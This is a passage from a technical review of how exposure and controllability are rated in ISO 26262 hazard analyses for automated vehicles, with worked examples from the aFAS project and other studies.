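| Motorway, another car very close behind | 0.7% | S3, C3 | E2 | B |
| Motorway, another car somewhat farther behind | 9.5% | S3, C2 | E3 | B |
| City traffic | 20% | S2, C2 | E4 | B |

All three groups need ASIL B when rated separately. Merging them and using the worst severity and controllability would give ASIL D, which is too high because the worst crashes would get the exposure rating of ordinary city traffic.

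A better way is to go through the groups from worst to mildest and count, at each step, only the scenes that are at least that bad. The ASIL table depends only on the sum of the classes, so S + C can serve as the measure of how bad a scene is. The rule is then

class sum = max over k of [k + E(total share of scenes with S + C ≥ k)],

where E is the exposure class for the share in parentheses, and scenes with S0 or C0 do not count. For k = 6, the share is 0.7%, which gives 6 + 2 = 8. For k = 5, it is 10.2%, which gives 5 + 4 = 9. For k = 4, it is 30.2%, which gives 4 + 4 = 8. The highest sum is 9, so the safety goal needs ASIL C. Rating the groups separately missed this because two of them together take up just over 10% of driving time, although neither does so alone.

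The shares add up correctly only if the scenes do not overlap. Ploeg and colleagues arrange their tags in trees, where tags in the same layer exclude each other. An analyst can therefore add the shares of two kinds of weather, but adding the share for "rain" to the share for "darkness" would count rainy nights twice, because those tags belong to different trees. Counting scenes twice makes the exposure too high, which costs money but is safe, while missing scenes make it too low.

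*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) avoids most of these problems by assigning exposure values only to functional scenarios. In its proposed method for a scenario database called MUSICC, each concrete scenario has a conditional probability, the chance of that exact version given that the functional scenario occurs. Adding detail divides up the conditional probability and leaves the exposure unchanged. The paper also suggests limiting how often any one functional scenario may cause harm of a given severity. Splitting becomes a problem again under this limit, because dividing one functional scenario into two would allow twice as much harm in total.

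### Why multiplying frequencies fails

Analysts often know how common each feature of a scene is but not how common the combination is. Multiplying the individual frequencies is reliable only if the features occur independently. If it rains during 8% of driving time and is dark during 10%, independence would put rain and darkness together at 0.8% of driving time, which is E2.

This is correct only if rain and darkness are independent. Suppose that both are more common in winter, and that the car drives for the same amount of time in each half of the year. All the numbers are invented.

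| Period | Rain | Darkness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter half-year | 14% | 18% | 2.52% |
| Summer half-year | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Whole year | 8% | 10% | 1.28% |

Within each half-year, rain and darkness are independent in this example, so multiplying works there. Over the whole year, the car spends 1.28% of its time in rainy darkness instead of 0.8%. Exposure is therefore E3, and an event with S3 and C3 needs ASIL C instead of ASIL B. Each additional feature that depends on the season, such as wet leaves or fog, can make the error larger.

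The correct calculation multiplies the share of rain by the share of rainy driving that takes place in the dark, which is 16% here:

P(rain and dark) = P(rain) × P(dark | rain) = 8% × 16% = 1.28%.

If nobody has measured this second number, the team can use the smaller of the two original shares, 8%, as an upper limit, because rainy darkness cannot be more common than rain. In this example, the upper limit gives the correct class, E3. With other numbers it may give a class that is too high, but never one that is too low. Multiplying the two original shares can give a result that is too high or too low, and it gives a positive share even to features that never occur together.

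*SAFARI* (2026), an industrial benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, uses a cruder rule as a simple baseline for the models. The rule starts with E4 for city roads and highways and E3 for parking. It subtracts one class if the weather is not clear, visibility is low, or both, which avoids treating bad weather and poor visibility as independent rare conditions. The rule still performs poorly on exposure. It also has the splitting problem, because mentioning rain lowers the rating even when the malfunction is equally dangerous in rain and sunshine.

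### Time or frequency

A catalog can store exposure as a share of driving time or as a number of occurrences per hour. The two are related by

share of time = occurrences per hour × average duration in hours.

Suppose another car cuts in three times an hour, and each cut-in lasts five seconds. Cut-ins then take up 0.4% of driving time, which is E2 when exposure is rated by duration. They also happen on almost every drive, which is E4 when it is rated by frequency. With S3 and C3, the event needs ASIL B under the duration rating and ASIL D under the frequency rating.

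Werling and colleagues choose between the scales by looking at how the dangerous behavior arises. A cut-in demands a reaction, and the danger is that the vehicle reacts late or not at all, so what matters is how often cut-ins happen. Following a truck is different because the vehicle handles this scenario continuously and could brake too little or accelerate at any moment. The rate of injuries is then

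λ_injury = p_s × λ_b × p_c × p_i,

where p_s is the share of driving time spent in the scenario and λ_b is how often the dangerous behavior occurs per hour in it. As before, p_c and p_i are the probabilities of a collision and of an injury.

Whether exposure is rated by frequency or by duration depends on the malfunction as well as the scenario. If a car fails to notice a cut-in, exposure is rated by how often cut-ins occur. If the car accelerates by itself and this happens to coincide with a cut-in, exposure is rated by the share of operating time that cut-ins take up. A catalog should store both frequency and duration, because either one alone is enough for only some malfunctions.

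In row 19 of the aFAS table, the protective vehicle fails to stop while a person is standing between it and an obstacle, such as a broken-down vehicle. Stolte and colleagues rate exposure as E2, reasoning that obstacles occur on the hard shoulder about once a week and that a vehicle rarely stops in the gap between the protective vehicle and the one it follows.

An obstacle once a week would be E3 on the frequency scale, because that is more often than once a month. The E2 rating therefore depends on the second half of the explanation. Fewer than 12 of the about 52 obstacles a year, or under a quarter, would have to be vehicles that stop in the gap, which seems plausible. The time scale also gives E2. If the protective vehicle works 40 hours a week, 1% of its time is 24 minutes, and a weekly encounter at walking or cycling speed probably takes less than that.

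Choosing between E2 and E3 does not change the ASIL in this row, because S2 and C1 give QM at either level. The choice could matter on a narrow shoulder where the person cannot step aside, since S2 and C3 would give ASIL A at E2 and ASIL B at E3.

The choice of scale matters more in aFAS row 24, where the protective vehicle is passing an acceleration or deceleration lane when it switches to Manual Mode by mistake and drifts into traffic. The experts chose E4 because the vehicle passes such lanes on every deployment. That reasoning is based on frequency, but an unwanted change of mode is dangerous immediately, so the time scale would fit better. If there is a junction every 8 kilometers with two lanes of 250 meters each, these lanes make up about 6% of the route. That corresponds to E3, and the row would be rated ASIL A instead of B.

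The experts' rating of the safety goal is still reasonable. Under the same goal, the table also includes the case where the vehicle switches to Manual Mode by mistake while standing on a sloping shoulder, which has similar consequences. The goal's exposure should be the total for all such places, which could easily exceed 10%.

The frequency scale has another weakness for driverless vehicles, because its classes refer to what drivers experience in a year or month, and an automated taxi may drive far more than a private car. In Werling and colleagues' simplified example of a partly blocked lane, the scenario occurs once every 50 hours, which is eight times in the usual 400 hours a year, or E2. A taxi that drove 4,000 hours a year would meet it 80 times a year, which is at least E3. The danger per hour is the same for both vehicles, but the ASIL rises from B to C. A team that compares the two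 should therefore calculate both ratings with the same number of hours.

### Where the figures come from

The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) publishes VDA 702, a catalog of situations with exposure classes. According to Schranner and colleagues, the VDA derived the classes for representative cases from statistical data. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* recommends such catalogs as a source of exposure values for a wide range of scenarios.

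Shared tables save work and stop companies from rating the same situation differently. They are less useful for a generated catalog because the tables are short and the catalog's scenes are specific. Kemmann reports that companies agree on common classes in laborious meetings, which is feasible only for limited lists. When no entry matches exactly, analysts tend to choose a similar one. They could also combine several entries, such as motorway, rain and darkness, but they would need to know how these are correlated.

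Kemmann instead describes situations in an ontology, so that software can compare a new situation with those a team has already rated. A special case can never be more common than the general case, so "motorway in rain" must not have a higher exposure class than "motorway". This check is useful for finding contradictions in a large catalog, but it cannot detect splitting. For example, a scenario rated E4 could be split into fifteen scenes rated E2 and still pass.

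SAE J2980 is a guide to choosing severity, exposure and controllability classes under ISO 26262. Stolte and colleagues found it of limited use for aFAS because it focuses on systems that control a vehicle's motion and does not consider work on the hard shoulder. The project investigated a few exposure values itself, such as how often vehicles make an emergency stop on the shoulder, and relied on expert judgment for the rest.

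Driving data can fill such gaps. Werling and colleagues estimate how often a scenario occurs from sources such as data from customers' cars, and stress that analysts have to specify the limits of each parameter precisely. In the blocked-lane example, analysts have to decide how far an obstacle must stick out to count. If the limit is 20 centimeters instead of 50, the same recordings will contain more occurrences and the exposure class may rise, so an exposure figure is incomplete without the limits used.

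The amount of data also affects how certain the rating is. Suppose the estimate of one blocked lane every 50 hours came from 20 occurrences in 1,000 hours of driving. (Werling and colleagues do not present it this way.) If occurrences are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 12 to 31 occurrences per 1,000 hours, or about 5 to 12.4 a year at 400 hours of driving a year. E3 begins at 12 a year, so 1,000 hours of data is not quite enough to rule it out. With 200 occurrences in 10,000 hours, the interval would be about 7 to 9 a year, which is clearly E2.

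A scenario that nobody has recorded can still occur. After 1,000 hours without an occurrence, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. For a car that drives 400 hours a year, that is 1.2 occurrences a year, so the data would not support even a rating of E1, which means less than once a year. Werling and colleagues are similarly cautious about sensor failures. In one of their examples, a sensor has detected all 1,000 pedestrians in a test, and they still assume that it will miss one in 1,002.

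These calculations account only for chance variation in the data and do not correct for data from the wrong drivers, roads or countries. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, aim to reduce this problem by collecting data from ordinary production cars. They doubt that isolated roadside cameras can provide a representative picture of traffic.

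Cars cannot transmit everything they record, because storage and bandwidth are limited and the data may be personal. The researchers therefore plan to compress each drive in two stages. Software first labels each vehicle with one lengthwise and one sideways action at each moment, such as "decelerate" and "change lane". It then fits an equation to each action, so that a few numbers are enough to reconstruct the movement. In the example, these are the six coefficients of a fifth-degree polynomial. From the transmitted data, the researchers want to calculate how common each scenario is and how its parameters are distributed and correlated.

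Analysts need correlations to avoid the multiplication error. Correlations also matter for SOTIF under ISO 21448. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the standard distinguishes between being in a scenario where a hazard can do harm and meeting a condition that triggers the hazard. Analysts who use exposure to argue that risk is low have to account for the dependence between the two. For example, low sun may blind a camera and also be most common on the roads and at the times that people commute. The project had not yet settled on a way to represent the correlations, and the paper outlines the method without reporting exposure figures.

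### When the vehicle's decisions change its exposure

These sources all treat exposure as a fact about traffic that analysts can look up or measure before designing the vehicle. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) object in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that this does not work for an automated vehicle, because the situations it gets into depend on its own earlier decisions, and avoiding dangerous situations is an important part of making it safe.

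One example is a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on a dry road. For an ordinary car, analysts ask how often a driver needs to brake much harder than that. They can find out from data on how people drive, which does not depend on the brake system under analysis. An automated vehicle may be programmed to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² because passengers find it uncomfortable. It then keeps longer distances and rarely needs more than 4 m/s², so a decision about comfort changes the exposure rating of the brake fault.

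In a hypothetical example, human drivers might need to brake that hard twice a month (E3), and the cautious automated vehicle twice a year (E2). If the event is rated S3 and C3, the lower exposure rating reduces the ASIL from C to B.

Warg and colleagues warn that this can lead to circular reasoning. The brakes would get a lower ASIL because the vehicle keeps a safe distance, but choosing that distance requires an accurate estimate of braking performance. If a fault weakens the brakes and the planning software does not detect it, the vehicle keeps a distance that is safe only with fully working brakes. The requirement remains, but part of it now applies to the software that estimates braking performance and chooses the distance.

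Lowering the exposure rating because of a comfort limit resembles crediting a planned safety mechanism, which is not allowed, but the two cases are not identical. A comfort limit may be part of the intended function in the item definition, and analysts have to assume some intended function to rate anything. They can use the lower exposure if they also analyze the case in which the vehicle follows too closely and give it a separate safety goal. Without that second analysis, they reduce the ASIL of the brakes by relying on software that has no safety requirement.

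The vehicle's decisions can also raise exposure. The hypothetical emergency brake from the beginning was rated E3 and ASIL C because cars spend about 5% of their time on a motorway with someone close behind. If other drivers lose patience with a slow automated car and follow it closely for 11% of the time, exposure becomes E4 and the same fault needs ASIL D. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* points out that some researchers estimate exposure from human-driven traffic, which may not reflect the situations that automated vehicles get into.

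Warg and colleagues also object that a HARA normally uses one exposure value for a scenario, even though exposure varies with time and place. Snow depends on the season, and pedestrians cross some streets far more often than others. Warg and colleagues worry mainly that a single value makes the design too conservative, because the vehicle has to be as careful in July as in January. The average can also be too low. If pedestrians step into the road during 2% of driving time across a city, exposure is E3, but a shuttle that drives only between a school and a station may spend 15% of its time in that scenario, which is E4.

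### Rating for one domain, and rating again

The shuttle's developers can solve their problem by rating exposure within the vehicle's own operational design domain. The aFAS experts did this when they counted the situations the protective vehicle encounters on its deployments instead of those an average truck encounters on German roads. This is the obvious choice for a vehicle with a fixed route, but it helps less for a car that may drive anywhere in a country, because that car's domain includes both winter and summer, and both quiet and busy streets.

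Analysts also have to measure exposure as a share of the right total time. Suppose an automated system works only in traffic jams, which make up 5% of a car's driving time, and a certain scenario fills 8% of the time in jams. The scenario rates E3 as a share of the system's operating time, but E2 as a share of all driving time, where it makes up only 0.4%. The HARA does not specify the failure rate λ, but the risk model behind it multiplies λ by the exposure E, so both have to refer to the same hours. If λ is the number of failures per hour of automated driving, the correct class is E3, and using all driving time would understate the exposure.

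A narrower domain can remove scenarios altogether. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a traffic-jam system does not operate in rain or at construction sites. Rain can still begin while the system is active, so exposure to rain is lower but not zero, and the vehicle has to recognize that it is leaving its domain. In the aFAS table, a failure to stop after leaving the permitted conditions is a hazardous event with ASIL B. Werling and colleagues add that human drivers may also have fewer accidents in the narrower domain, and a system required to be safer than human drivers would then have to meet a stricter target.

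After any such change, Werling and colleagues reassess the hazardous events, including new ones. Repeating the analysis is also the usual reply to the charge of circular reasoning. A team describes how the vehicle is supposed to drive, rates exposure on that basis, changes the design if the risk is too high, and then rates exposure again. Some of the researchers behind *The Quantitative Risk Norm* had proposed such a process in 2016, and the aFAS group used a similar one. In 2020, Christian Neurohr and others proposed adding limits, set by regulators, on exposure to hazardous scenarios.

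Warg and colleagues now think repetition is feasible for simple vehicles such as the one in aFAS but will not scale to more advanced ones, because nobody can show that the list of situations is complete. They would instead set limits on how often accidents may happen. Their criticism of completeness is convincing, but it concerns missing scenarios more than exposure. For a known scenario, repeating the analysis resolves the circularity, provided that the final rating uses the same driving behavior as the finished vehicle. This takes a lot of work if the behavior keeps changing. A software update that shortens the following distance can raise exposure to hard braking even if the brakes are unchanged, so the team has to recheck the old ratings.

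Warg and colleagues would also let the vehicle use current information while it drives. Its own sensors, roadside sensors, online services or stored statistics could show that snow is likely on this road today, and the vehicle could then slow down or keep more distance. This is much more precise than using one exposure class for the whole year. Other researchers have proposed updating the whole HARA in real time. However, current information cannot replace the rating made during development, because the ASIL determines how carefully engineers design and test a component, which they do before the vehicle is on the road. The information must also be reliable enough for safety decisions, as Warg and colleagues point out, so its sources need safety requirements too.

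Data from vehicles in operation can show whether the original estimates were right. Werling and colleagues monitor how actual traffic differs from their model, and can temporarily switch the system off on certain stretches of road. Ploeg and colleagues would require developers to upload driving data almost in real time, and add it to the scenario database after removing personal information. This would gradually replace figures based on human drivers with figures from automated vehicles. The new figures would still depend on the software version in use, so the database should record it with each count.

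## How is controllability rated when nobody is driving?

Severity and exposure still make sense without a driver, but controllability, as engineers usually explain it, is harder to apply. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* describes it as the ability of an average driver, in suitable condition and with standard training, to avoid the harm. Helen Monkhouse, a safety engineer at HORIBA MIRA, writes in the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020) that automotive safety practice is built on the idea of a driver who is in control and responsible.

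ISO 26262's definition of controllability refers to the "persons involved". According to FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, these can include the driver, the passengers and people near the vehicle. A team can therefore still rate controllability when there is no driver, but fewer people could act to avoid harm.

### Who is left to react

Passengers can do little to control the vehicle. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that they may be blind or may never have learned to drive. There may also be no pedals or steering wheel. Stolte and colleagues expect controllability to be very low in general for Level 4 and 5 vehicles that carry passengers.

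Other drivers can brake or swerve, and pedestrians can step aside. Whether they succeed depends on the distance, the speed and what they can see. Nolte and colleagues consider these road users' ability to cope difficult to determine without a detailed description of the scenario. This is a problem for a catalog that describes each scene in a few words.

Remote staff may be able to stop the vehicle, but only if they notice the fault in time and the connection works. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes robotaxis that stopped in large numbers because a concert elsewhere in the area had overloaded the mobile network. Even with a good connection, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 meters for every second an operator takes to react. The paper also treats the vehicle's supporting infrastructure as part of the item. On that reading, a remote stop function is one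 of the item's own safety mechanisms, so the team can't credit it in the first rating.

People at the site can face the same time pressure. In the delivery depot that Pandey and colleagues analyzed, workers can press emergency buttons that stop all vehicles within 10 meters. Suppose a van is driving straight toward a worker beside a button at the depot's maximum speed of 15 mph and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs almost 4 meters to stop, so the worker has less than a second to press the button after the van comes within 10 meters.

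### Rating every event C3

The simplest option is to assume that nobody can avoid the harm and rate every hazard C3. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017) did this in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* for a Level 5 vehicle under development at the supplier Continental. They found 176 hazards and estimated only severity and exposure. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that controllability ratings will generally rise to C3 from Level 3 upward and that most safety goals will therefore get high ASILs.

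The ASIL table shows how large the effect can be. Leaving out the zero classes, there are 12 combinations of severity and exposure.

| Controllability | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The effect on a real catalog depends on how its events are spread over these combinations. The aFAS table can be used to check this because Stolte and colleagues published all three ratings for every row. The next table covers the 53 rows for the three automated modes. Its right-hand column shows the result of setting every controllability rating to C3 while leaving events with S0 or E0 at QM.

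| ASIL | Experts' ratings | With C3 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| QM | 29 | 20 |
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 20 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 17 |
| D | 2 | 13 |

Ten of the project's 17 safety goals, instead of three, would then carry ASIL D. The hardware requirements alone would be considerably stricter. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* gives the target for random hardware failures as 100 per billion hours for ASIL B and 10 for ASIL D.

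Some of the new ratings are hard to defend. In row 30a, the protective vehicle passes a junction too far to the left and sticks out into the right lane. It is otherwise driving normally, at about 10 km/h with its warning board on. The experts chose C0 because other drivers can see the vehicle and go around it. With C3, the event gets ASIL D, the same as a vehicle whose wheels suddenly turn to full lock.

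Still, a blanket C3 has advantages for a large catalog. Nobody has to judge how people would react in thousands of scenes, and software can group the scenes by severity alone. Controllability can't make the rating too low. C3 is also correct for an automated car that steers into oncoming traffic on a country road.

### Faults that a driver used to handle

A team that rates its automated driving system C3 can still overlook the base vehicle. Developers often add automation to an existing car, whose brakes, steering and drivetrain already have ASILs. The manufacturer set those ASILs assuming that a competent driver would cope with some faults.

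*The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists driver reactions that engineers have taken for granted: pressing the brake pedal harder when the power assist fails, keeping control of the car after a tire bursts, and pumping the brakes when the anti-lock system fails on a slick road. If the automation can't do the same, the ASILs assigned with a human driver in mind are too low. The automation's developers may not know what the manufacturer assumed, because the original hazard analysis is usually confidential.

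Koopman and colleagues recommend obtaining or reconstructing these assumptions. Where that is impossible, developers should analyze the vehicle's components themselves and also treat defects reported in comparable production cars as possible faults. Those defects include uncommanded acceleration, delayed braking and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's direction of travel.

The aFAS experts rated unwanted acceleration QM for a vehicle with a person at the wheel. If they had kept that rating for the unmanned modes, nothing in the HARA would have required the empty vehicle to remain stationary. They reassessed the fault for Safe Halt and rated it ASIL B.

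### Rating other people's reactions

The second option is to judge, scene by scene, whether the people around the vehicle could avoid the harm. Menzel and colleagues count other road users' reactions as part of controllability, and the aFAS experts relied almost entirely on those reactions. They did so even for some faults with a driver on board, such as the two cases of unexpected braking in a convoy (rows 1 and 3 of their table), where only the driver behind can prevent the crash.

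Row 1 has a controllability rating of C2 and row 3 has C3, although the reason given for both ratings is the same (a gap of 35 meters, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s²). The protective vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² in row 1 and as hard as it can in row 3, but the table has no figure for this maximum braking.

The following calculation assumes that both vehicles start at 90 km/h, the upper end of the range in the table, and that each brakes at a constant rate. It takes "as hard as it can" to mean a deceleration of 8 m/s².

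| | Row 1 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Braking of the protective vehicle | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² (assumed) |
| Its stopping distance | 78 m | 39 m |
| Distance available to the follower, including the gap | 113 m | 74 m |
| Distance the follower needs | 90 m | 90 m |
| Result | No collision; smallest gap about 21.5 m | Collision at about 49 km/h |
| Experts' rating | C2, ASIL B | C3, ASIL C |

The result in row 3 doesn't depend on the exact figure. At 6 m/s² the follower would still hit the protective vehicle, though only at about 20 km/h.

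Row 1 now looks too strict, since the follower stops with plenty of room. But the experts also noted that speeding and tailgating are common on German motorways, so they were presumably thinking of drivers who do worse than the one in the calculation. As long as the follower brakes harder and matches the other vehicle's speed before that vehicle stops, the smallest safe gap is

g = a × b × τ² / (2 × (b − a)),

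where a is the deceleration of the vehicle in front, b that of the follower, and τ the reaction time. For row 1 this gives 13.5 meters, or about half a second of driving. At a gap of 35 meters, a driver could take up to 2.4 seconds to react. C2 therefore amounts to a claim that between 1% and 10% of followers are closer or slower than this. For row 3, at the assumed 8 m/s², the follower would need a gap of about 51 meters, and C3 is right if more than 10% of drivers in a convoy keep less.

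Anyone with traffic recordings can check such claims. A scenario database with the distribution of following distances contains much of the information needed to rate controllability for false braking, and software can apply the calculation to every scene where another vehicle is following. Reaction times are harder to obtain from recordings, because ordinary traffic contains few sudden stops without a visible reason.

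### How the steering limit changed a rating

If a rating depends on other people's reactions, engineers can improve it by giving those people more time to react. The aFAS group did this by limiting steering, which lowered the rating of the goal of staying behind the shoulder markings from ASIL D to ASIL B. The experts rated steering beyond the limit and within it as follows.

| | Steering beyond the limit | Steering within the limit |
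|---|---|---|
| What happens | The vehicle turns in an arc across both lanes to the guardrail | The vehicle drifts sideways at, for example, 0.4 m/s |
| Ratings | S3, E4, C3 | S2, E4, C2 (hidden behind a truck) or S3, E4, C1 (in plain view) |
| ASIL | D | B |
| Safety goal | Prevent steering beyond the limit | Prevent crossing the shoulder markings |

Nolte and colleagues give the limit as 3 degrees. The following estimate assumes that the vehicle drives at 10 km/h, its axles are 4.5 meters apart, the limit refers to the angle of the front wheels, and full lock is 40 degrees. The vehicle then takes about 8 seconds to move 3 meters sideways at the limit and about 2 seconds at full lock. A truck approaching at 80 km/h covers 180 meters in the first case and under 50 in the second. It needs 75 meters to stop with the reaction time and braking from row 1.

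The steering limit inherited the ASIL D rating, but Nolte and colleagues expected that a limiter could meet it with manageable effort, which would hardly be true of a system that recognizes lane markings. The limit restricts the vehicle little, since motorway curves are wide enough to follow with 3 degrees of steering.

If every hazardous event had been rated C3, the crash in plain view would have been S3, E4 and C3 with or without the limit, and the lane-keeping goal would have stayed at ASIL D. Engineers would have had no reason in the HARA to make the vehicle drift slowly instead of quickly, although the difference could save a life.

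### How much a reaction test can prove

Stolte and colleagues state that they rated controllability by expert judgment alone. Some of that judgment drew on industry experience. For example, the steering supplier Bosch reported that drivers cannot control a fault that turns the wheels to full lock. The experts did not measure how drivers behind a drifting or braking protective vehicle would react.

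Experiments have studied a related case, in which a person in the automated car has to take over. *Driver brake vs. steer response to sudden forward collision scenario* tested how 48 undistracted volunteers in a driving simulator responded to a sudden obstacle. Some drives were manual, and others started in automated mode with or without collision avoidance support. People who took over from the automation reacted more slowly than people who had been driving all along. Unlike those who took over, the manual drivers tended to steer around the obstacle instead of braking.

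This is a reason not to copy a controllability rating from an ordinary car to a Level 3 system, even though someone is sitting at the wheel. It provides no evidence about the following drivers and pedestrians on whom a driverless vehicle depends. They may react differently again, because they do not expect a car to stop for no visible reason.

These tests also need more participants than one might expect. If everyone avoids the crash, the number of participants determines what the result can support at 95% confidence.

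| Participants, all successful | Share of people who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 48 | At least 94% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

A perfect result with 48 people would thus support C2 but not C1. Nobody can run a test with 299 people for every scene in a catalog. A practical compromise is to start from C3 and test or calculate only the scenes where a lower class would change a safety goal's ASIL.

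### Counting the system as the driver

Some authors keep the controllability scale but change who does the controlling. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) defines controllability as the ability of "the driver or system" to prevent or mitigate the hazard, without mentioning that this departs from the standard. If the system's own reactions count, analysts can rate almost any fault in a well-designed vehicle as easy to control. Pandey and colleagues similarly counted the depot vans' emergency braking toward controllability.

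*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026) makes the change openly and with more safeguards. Three of its six authors work at Torc Robotics, which belongs to Daimler Truck. The paper divides controllability into two parts. "Transferability" is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback system that brings it to a safe state in time. "Predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to a response.

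"In time" refers to the fault-tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the earliest moment it could cause a hazardous event. Both parts have four classes, and class 0 is the best.

| Class | Transferability (T) | Predictability (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A redundant system takes over without interruption | All measures stay within their limits |
| 1 | A reliable fallback with reduced function, such as a stop on the shoulder | Isolated deviations with an explanation |
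| 2 | The fallback works only under some conditions and may end with a stop in the lane | At least one measure fails in certain conditions or for certain observers |
| 3 | No fallback in time, or one that creates unacceptable new risks | One measure fails systematically, or several fail together |

Predictability has four measures, and the worst result determines the class. One measure compares the vehicle's path with the movements a reference model predicts for that situation. Another checks whether turn signals and brake lights match what the vehicle does, and a third counts unexplained jerks and hard braking.

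The remaining measure is how clear the vehicle's intention is to an observer. Shinde and colleagues define it as

clarity = 1 − H / log n,

where n is the number of maneuvers the observer considers possible and H is the entropy, a measure of the observer's uncertainty about them. Take a pedestrian who wonders whether an approaching car will yield. If both answers seem equally likely, clarity is 0. At 90% for yielding it is 0.53, and at certainty it is 1. The intention also has to become clear early enough. If the pedestrian must decide within three seconds and needs one second to respond, two seconds are left.

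The two classes produce a combined controllability class:

C = min(3, T + p),

where p is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2, and 2 for P3. A vehicle with a reliable fallback (T1) that confuses some pedestrians (P2) gets C2. Shinde and colleagues call this formula illustrative and mention alternatives, such as taking the worse of the two classes. The choice can matter. A vehicle with a perfect fallback whose behavior nobody can anticipate (T0, P3) gets C2 under the formula and C3 under the alternative.

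### The gap between design and evidence

The most useful part of the proposal for a scenario catalog is a comparison between what a fallback should do and what it can do in a particular scene:

ΔT = T achievable − T designed.

A positive gap means the evidence falls short of the design. Suppose engineers claim T1 for a truck because it can pull over to the shoulder. In a scene where parked vehicles block the shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, which is T2, so the gap is 1. Shinde and colleagues would have the team qualify the claim, test further or exclude such scenes from the operational design domain. At a gap of 2 or more, the claim is invalid for that scene unless the team changes the design or the domain. Software could search a catalog for positive gaps if the scenes include details such as a blocked shoulder.

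Real incidents show why the comparison has to be specific. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the pedestrian underneath. Pulling over is normally a better fallback than stopping in the lane, but here it did further harm. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work, some by immobilizing themselves. A HARA might rate a stationary car C0 because other drivers can easily avoid it, but a patient waiting for an ambulance stuck behind it can do nothing about the delay.

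To assign a transferability class, the team has to record the operating conditions, the type of fault, the scene, the fallback maneuver and the time available. It also records how long the vehicle took to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach a safe state, where it stopped, and how often the maneuver succeeded. Shinde and colleagues base the class on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, and they reject any class without these details. They give no universal thresholds, because acceptable values differ between vehicles and conditions.

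This requires a lot of testing. To show 99% success, a team would need 299 trials without a failure for each combination of fault and operating conditions. Ten types of fault in ten sets of conditions would take almost 30,000 trials. Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that the number of tests limits what a team can claim and that the highest classes need additional methods, such as accelerated testing.

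### Does the proposal credit safety mechanisms?

The first rating must ignore the item's own safety mechanisms, including any fallback system. Suppose a steering fault in an automated car rates S3, E4 and C3, and therefore ASIL D, and the designers plan a second steering motor that takes over at once. If this is rated T0 and the car also has P0, the combined class is C0 and the event needs no ASIL, but only because the second motor works.

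Shinde and colleagues forbid counting a fallback twice. A team that credits it as controllability may not also present it as the measure that satisfies the resulting ASIL, unless the fallback is part of the item definition and the team can justify relying on it in that hazardous event. The rule in the standard is stricter, and the designers in the example would break it the first time they counted the motor.

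The conflict doesn't arise if the combined class is, as the paper states, supplementary evidence that neither replaces the standard's controllability rating nor lowers any ASIL. Elsewhere, however, the paper enters the combined class into the ASIL table and says that it informs the choice of the controllability class. These statements are compatible only if the combined class can confirm or raise the normal rating but never reduce it. Used this way, transferability is mainly a test of the finished safety concept. The steering keeps its ASIL D, and the trials help show whether the second motor meets it.

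Predictability is closer to what the standard already requires. Shinde and colleagues quote the standard's definition of controllability as covering only the driver's reactions, but FAME's wording includes people near the vehicle. Measuring what those people can anticipate can therefore support the existing controllability rating.

For a HARA, though, the team would have to measure it while the vehicle is malfunctioning. A car that has signaled clearly and driven smoothly for years can still brake for no reason, and its record won't help the driver behind react. The measure for unexplained braking has a related weakness. It doesn't count a justified hard stop for a pedestrian, but a driver behind who can't see the pedestrian has no more time to react than if a malfunction had caused the braking.

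## Do different assessors give a scenario the same rating?

Rating severity, exposure and controllability requires judgment, and a catalog with thousands of entries needs either many assessors or software to make those judgments. If the assessors disagree, an entry's ASIL depends partly on who rated it. Two groups may rate the same event differently (inter-rater variation), and so may one group on different days (intra-rater variation). Schranner and colleagues expect both kinds even when good data tables are available, and see this as a further reason to rate cautiously.

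### Twelve experts and a driverless pod

The best evidence on experts comes from a workshop of 12 engineers, reported in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017). The engineers came from North America and Europe, most of them from suppliers. Eight were functional safety specialists who had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262. The engineers assessed a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel or pedals. The two hazardous events were the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist and the pod braking for no reason.

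The engineers worked in three groups of four and rated both events in each of four 25-minute rounds. The researchers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds, but each moderator stayed at the same table. Before the third round, the researchers handed out rules for rating severity and controllability.

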